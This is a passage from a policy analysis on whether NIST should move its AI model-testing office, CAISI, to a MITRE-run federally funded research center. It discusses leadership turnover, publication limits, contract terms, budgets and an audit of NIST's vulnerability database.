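
The administration removed Burns four days into the job. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote that many people blamed his removal on the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and left in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) described this as a resignation, while Khanna also mentioned reports that the White House had forced Fall out. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head while still running the rest of the agency. News reports in July suggested the administration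 would name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November.

The officials above the director were changing too. Around April, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage CAISI. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. The next month the White House fired Cairncross and chose the Pentagon's chief information officer to replace him, according to DiMolfetta's *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (2026).

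The testers kept working through much of this. In July, the month Fall left, they finished assessing one Chinese model and published a joint report with the British institute on another. A technical team can manage for a while without a director, but it has a harder time winning money from Congress, negotiating new terms with OpenAI or Google, or persuading a good researcher to join an office whose last two leaders stayed four days and three months.

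An FFRDC would have given its leaders some protection. The White House couldn't have dismissed Burns directly if Burns had worked for MITRE. It could have asked NIST to press MITRE for a different project leader, and many federal contracts give the agency a say over key staff. But MITRE could have objected, or moved Burns to less visible work on the same tests. NIST, as the sponsor, would not have had this protection. Its AI office would still have had an acting head, and MITRE's engineers would have waited longer for decisions about what to test next.

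### MITRE's trouble in 2025

MITRE also faced cuts in 2025. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, canceled MITRE contracts worth more than $28 million. That spring, MITRE told Virginia officials that it would lay off 442 people at its McLean headquarters. This was under 5% of its roughly 10,000 employees, but probably more people than the NCF has ever employed.

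There is no public sign that the cuts reached the NCF. NIST ordered about $20 million of AI work from MITRE that autumn, so their relationship evidently survived. The layoffs are still evidence against the idea that a nonprofit operator shelters its staff from politics. Federal employees facing layoffs have rights to notice, appeal and sometimes another post, whereas a contractor's employees can lose their jobs soon after the agency cancels the work.

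The more alarming episode concerned the CVE program, a catalog that assigns standard numbers to security flaws. Security companies, government agencies and software makers use the numbers to be sure they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE has run the program since 1999, in recent years through the FFRDC it operates for the Department of Homeland Security.

On April 15, 2025, Yosry Barsoum of MITRE warned the board of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program that MITRE's contract to run the program would expire the next day. Barsoum expected an interruption to damage vulnerability databases, security products and the response to attacks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which pays for the program, extended the contract that night for 11 months. Several board members had meanwhile announced a foundation to take over the program, because they no longer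 wanted it to depend on a single government sponsor. CISA later described the problem as one of contract administration, not a lack of money.

An FFRDC's long-term agreement commits the sponsor to a relationship, but as the CVE case shows, work stops if the sponsor lets the order for it run out. An AI center modeled on the NCF would have the same weakness, and probably a worse one, because NIST's two AI orders from MITRE lasted only a year each. If an order expired the week a developer submitted a new model, the government's 30 days with the model might be over before NIST signed another order.

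CISA's late extension prevented a gap, and MITRE has now run the program for 27 years. The NCF has also operated continuously since 2014, under three presidents. CAISI is only three years old, so it could not have matched this record, and it is already on its third name. MITRE's record is better evidence of steadiness than anything CAISI can offer so far.

Some of the difference comes from the subject. Few politicians object to a guide on securing a hospital's network, so successive administrations have had little reason to interfere with the NCF. Presidents now have strong opinions about particular companies that build advanced AI, and a contractor that tested those companies' models would attract the same attention as CAISSI. The cancellations of 2025 suggest that its legal form would not protect it much.

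Commerce could reduce the risk of a lapse by making each order for routine testing last two or three years and requiring NIST to decide whether to extend it at least six months before it ends. It could also pay for the work in advance where the law allows. These steps would make it harder for NIST to stop paying for poor work, but that is a reasonable tradeoff because the tests have to be ready whenever a new model arrives.

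### The White House and CAISSI's reports

NIST's careers page still describes CAISI as reporting directly to NIST's director. But two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at CAISI were asked this autumn to report informally to a White House office.

The arrangement has a sensible purpose. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce had shown the need to bring CAISSI's leaders closer to the people making decisions on AI, Reuters reported. Those people would learn more from whoever ran a test than from a summary that had passed through two layers of the Commerce Department. Some also hope the connection will bring the office more attention and money, according to ABC News.

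Critics fear that the White House will soften or bury findings that embarrass an AI company it favors. There is no public sign that it has changed a test result. But the risk is real, because an official who both briefs the White House and edits a technical report has a reason to avoid conclusions the White House won't like.

The government has already held back some findings. In June the administration told the office to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, which relied on The Wall Street Journal. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Cairncross among the officials behind the order and reports that the halt was to last until the government implemented the new executive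 order, with much of the evaluation moving to a classified process.

It is less clear how much has disappeared. The Standing refers to more than 40 evaluations published before the halt, but NIST's news list shows only a handful, so the figure probably includes tests that the office never made public. Since June, NIST has released assessments of three Chinese models, guidance on handling incidents during AI training and a draft on measuring uplift, so the Associated Press overstated the halt when it wrote in November that the office had stopped publishing its research. The order may have exempted Chinese models, or officials may have relaxed it in July.

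One identifiable loss is information about propaganda. The AI Action Plan directed the office to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions and censor its critics, and to publish the results "as appropriate." Khanna cited reports that the latest evaluations had left this out, and asked Commerce whether the office would test for it in future. NIST had stopped publishing reports on unreleased American models long before the order, so the order does not explain their absence.

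Members of both parties have objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that other researchers build on its findings and that its reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe models. He also supported the National Security Agency's role and wanted NSA and CAISI to work together. Sharing the work is sensible for most models, because NSA can keep details of an attack secret while CAISI publishes a general result.

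### Whether an FFRDC could have published anyway

An FFRDC would probably have stayed silent in June too. The rules for these centers require them to be objective and independent, but do not require their sponsoring agreements to include a right to publish.

A contractor's freedom to publish depends largely on which standard clause the agency puts in the contract. The general clause on data rights lets a contractor release data it first produced under the contract, unless the law or another part of the contract forbids it. The clause for "special works" requires the contractor to get written permission from the contracting officer first. NIST could use either for an AI center, but an agency worried about leaks would choose the second or add its own review to the first.

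MITRE is used to having its work reviewed before release. Its papers commonly carry a notice of approval for public release, and NIST publishes the NCCoE's practice guides. This causes few disputes over cybersecurity, where NIST wants as many people as possible to read the work. The NCF's record therefore gives no evidence of what MITRE would do if it wanted to publish an AI evaluation and NIST refused.

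Even the general clause would have helped with only some findings. The center could not release classified results, whatever its contract allowed. Budd noted that the executive order lets NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers, and a contractor couldn't overrule that decision. Developers would also insist on confidentiality before handing over an unreleased model. That would leave mostly unclassified tests of models anyone can use, the kind of work NIST has continued to publish.

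The center would have a financial reason not to use whatever freedom it had. MITRE has many customers, but an AI center would depend almost entirely on its sponsor, NIST, which could order less work the year after a report it disliked without mentioning the report. Managers at the center would know why funding had fallen and would be more careful next time. A university might publish anyway, because it has other income and its researchers care about academic freedom, though if it lost the contract it would still have to find them other work.

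Moving the testing to a contractor could also make it harder for outsiders to see. The Freedom of Information Act lets people request records from agencies, but it generally reaches a contractor's files only when an agency has them or the contractor keeps them on the agency's behalf. The law has limited force even against the White House. The administration declined to release key documents on its AI testing framework to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The nonprofit at least had a right to sue, which it might not have for notes that existed only on MITRE's computers.

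Congress could protect publication better than a contract could. For example, it could require a short public summary of every evaluation within 60 days of a model's release, and let the Commerce Secretary withhold a summary only by giving Congress a written reason. That rule could apply to CAISSI or to an FFRDC. The House bill would instead let developers veto the release of their information.

A law alone would not settle the matter. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office must by law post its annual reports to Congress online, but it has ended its public reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross protested that the reports help ensure the military fixes dangerous faults. Unlike Budd, who could only ask the White House to reconsider, they could point to a specific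 duty that the Pentagon had neglected. The testing office has unusually strong legal backing, so a contractor with only a clause in its agreement would be in a weaker position.

An FFRDC would make it harder for officials to change a finding before anyone else saw it. The White House can move CAISI's staff into its own offices, but it would need MITRE's agreement to borrow MITRE's engineers. A White House adviser who wanted a draft changed would also have to go through NIST and then MITRE's managers, so several people would know about the request. An FFRDC wouldn't stop the government from withholding a report after receiving it.

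### A contractor twice the size of the office

An FFRDC as large as the NCF would cost about $22 million a year, more than twice CAISSI's entire budget. CAISSI would have to tell this larger organization what to test and judge how well it did the work, while continuing its own evaluations.

Suppose CAISSI assigned six experts to this work and each cost $300,000 a year, including benefits, office space and computing. Together they would cost $1.8 million a year, nearly a fifth of the budget. Six seems a modest number for checking tests in hacking, biology, chemistry and the behavior of AI agents, since few people know more than one of these fields well. CAISSI would have fewer people for urgent tests if it took the six from its existing teams. With only one or two experts, it would have to accept much of the contractor's work without checking it.

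A large contractor team is not a problem in itself, since a few NIST scientists directed a larger MITRE team on the zero trust guide. NIST as a whole would be the sponsor, so CAISI could also rely on NIST's contracting officers and on scientists in other NIST laboratories. Those scientists understand measurement and security, but many of the important questions about advanced models are new to them as well.

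CAISI's lack of a permanent director makes this harder. Someone with authority has to decide what the center should test first, what counts as a dangerous result and whether to accept a disputed finding. Raman could do this as acting head, but he also runs the rest of NIST. A sponsor without a firm view tends to adopt its contractor's suggestions, including those for more work.

Congress would therefore have to fund both CAISSI and the contractor-run center. Keeping CAISSI at its present size and adding a center like the NCF would cost about $32 million a year, well above the $20 million the House bill would authorize. A better plan would spend some of the new money on CAISSI first. With the full $20 million, for example, CAISSI could hire experts in each field and buy a few million dollars' worth of tests from outside. After a year or two, it would know which tests it had trouble getting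 and whether a permanent contractor would be worth the expense.

### The audit of NIST's vulnerability database

NIST's recent record as a manager is another reason to start small. Its National Vulnerability Database adds details, such as severity scores and affected products, to the flaws listed by the CVE program. Security staff use these details to decide which flaws to fix first. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's inspector general found that NIST had managed the database poorly.

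A backlog began to build in February 2024, when the contract for processing entries in NIST's vulnerability database lapsed. It reached about 13,000 flaws that year and more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, according to *Commerce OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management* (Smith, 2026). NIST had said publicly that it expected to clear the backlog by September 2024. That would have meant processing about 6,200 flaws a month, and NIST had never managed more than 5,000, as The Record reported in *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective*. NIST admitted that it had no plan for reaching 6,200 a month.

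The auditors also criticized how NIST used its existing capacity. About 80% of flaws arrived with a severity score, but NIST calculated its own anyway, and its scores matched those of independent assessors only 12% of the time. CISA started a similar program in May 2024 and invited NIST to collaborate, but NIST didn't reply. Over the next year and a half, the two agencies repeated each other's work on at least 21,000 flaws, and at one point both paid the same contractor to do identical tasks.

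The duplicated work wasted little money. The inspector general put its cost at about $200,000, or less than $10 per flaw, and thought NIST could put another $800,000 to better use over two years by doing less scoring. The damage to users' trust was probably more serious. Fifty security professionals wrote to Congress and the Commerce Secretary in April 2024 to complain, and neither NIST nor the department answered them, according to The Record.

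NIST accepted all the recommendations. It has stopped routinely repeating severity scores and now prioritizes flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software that federal agencies use, and flaws in critical software. It also promised a strategic plan, a plan for the backlog and closer work with CISA. Smith reported that submissions could exceed 60,000 in 2026, so NIST will need these changes just to keep up. Michael Daniel, who heads the nonprofit Cyber Threat Alliance, thinks CISA should take over the database because NIST is short of resources and running such a service fits CISA's mission better.

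Parts of this story apply to an AI center. NIST let a contract lapse on work that thousands of organizations relied on, then set a target without checking whether anyone could meet it. AI testing also involves several agencies with overlapping duties, including CISA, so NIST could easily pay for a test that another agency had already run. An FFRDC would not have prevented any of these mistakes, because avoiding them was the government's responsibility. It might even have made the lapse more damaging, since more of the knowledge would have been outside NIST.

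The comparison has limits. The database is a high-volume service whose staff add similar details to tens of thousands of entries, whereas an AI center would run perhaps a few dozen complicated evaluations a year. A different part of NIST manages the database, and the audit did not examine the NCF or CAISSI. Auditors also chose the database because it was visibly failing, so it isn't representative of how NIST runs contracts. NIST has kept the NCF operating for 12 years without a known interruption, a closer and more favorable precedent for a research center.

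The NCF's record on planning, which the auditors also criticized, is less reassuring because several NCCoE projects have taken a long time. Before ordering a year of tests from any contractor, NIST should work out how many its own experts have time to check, and order no more than that.
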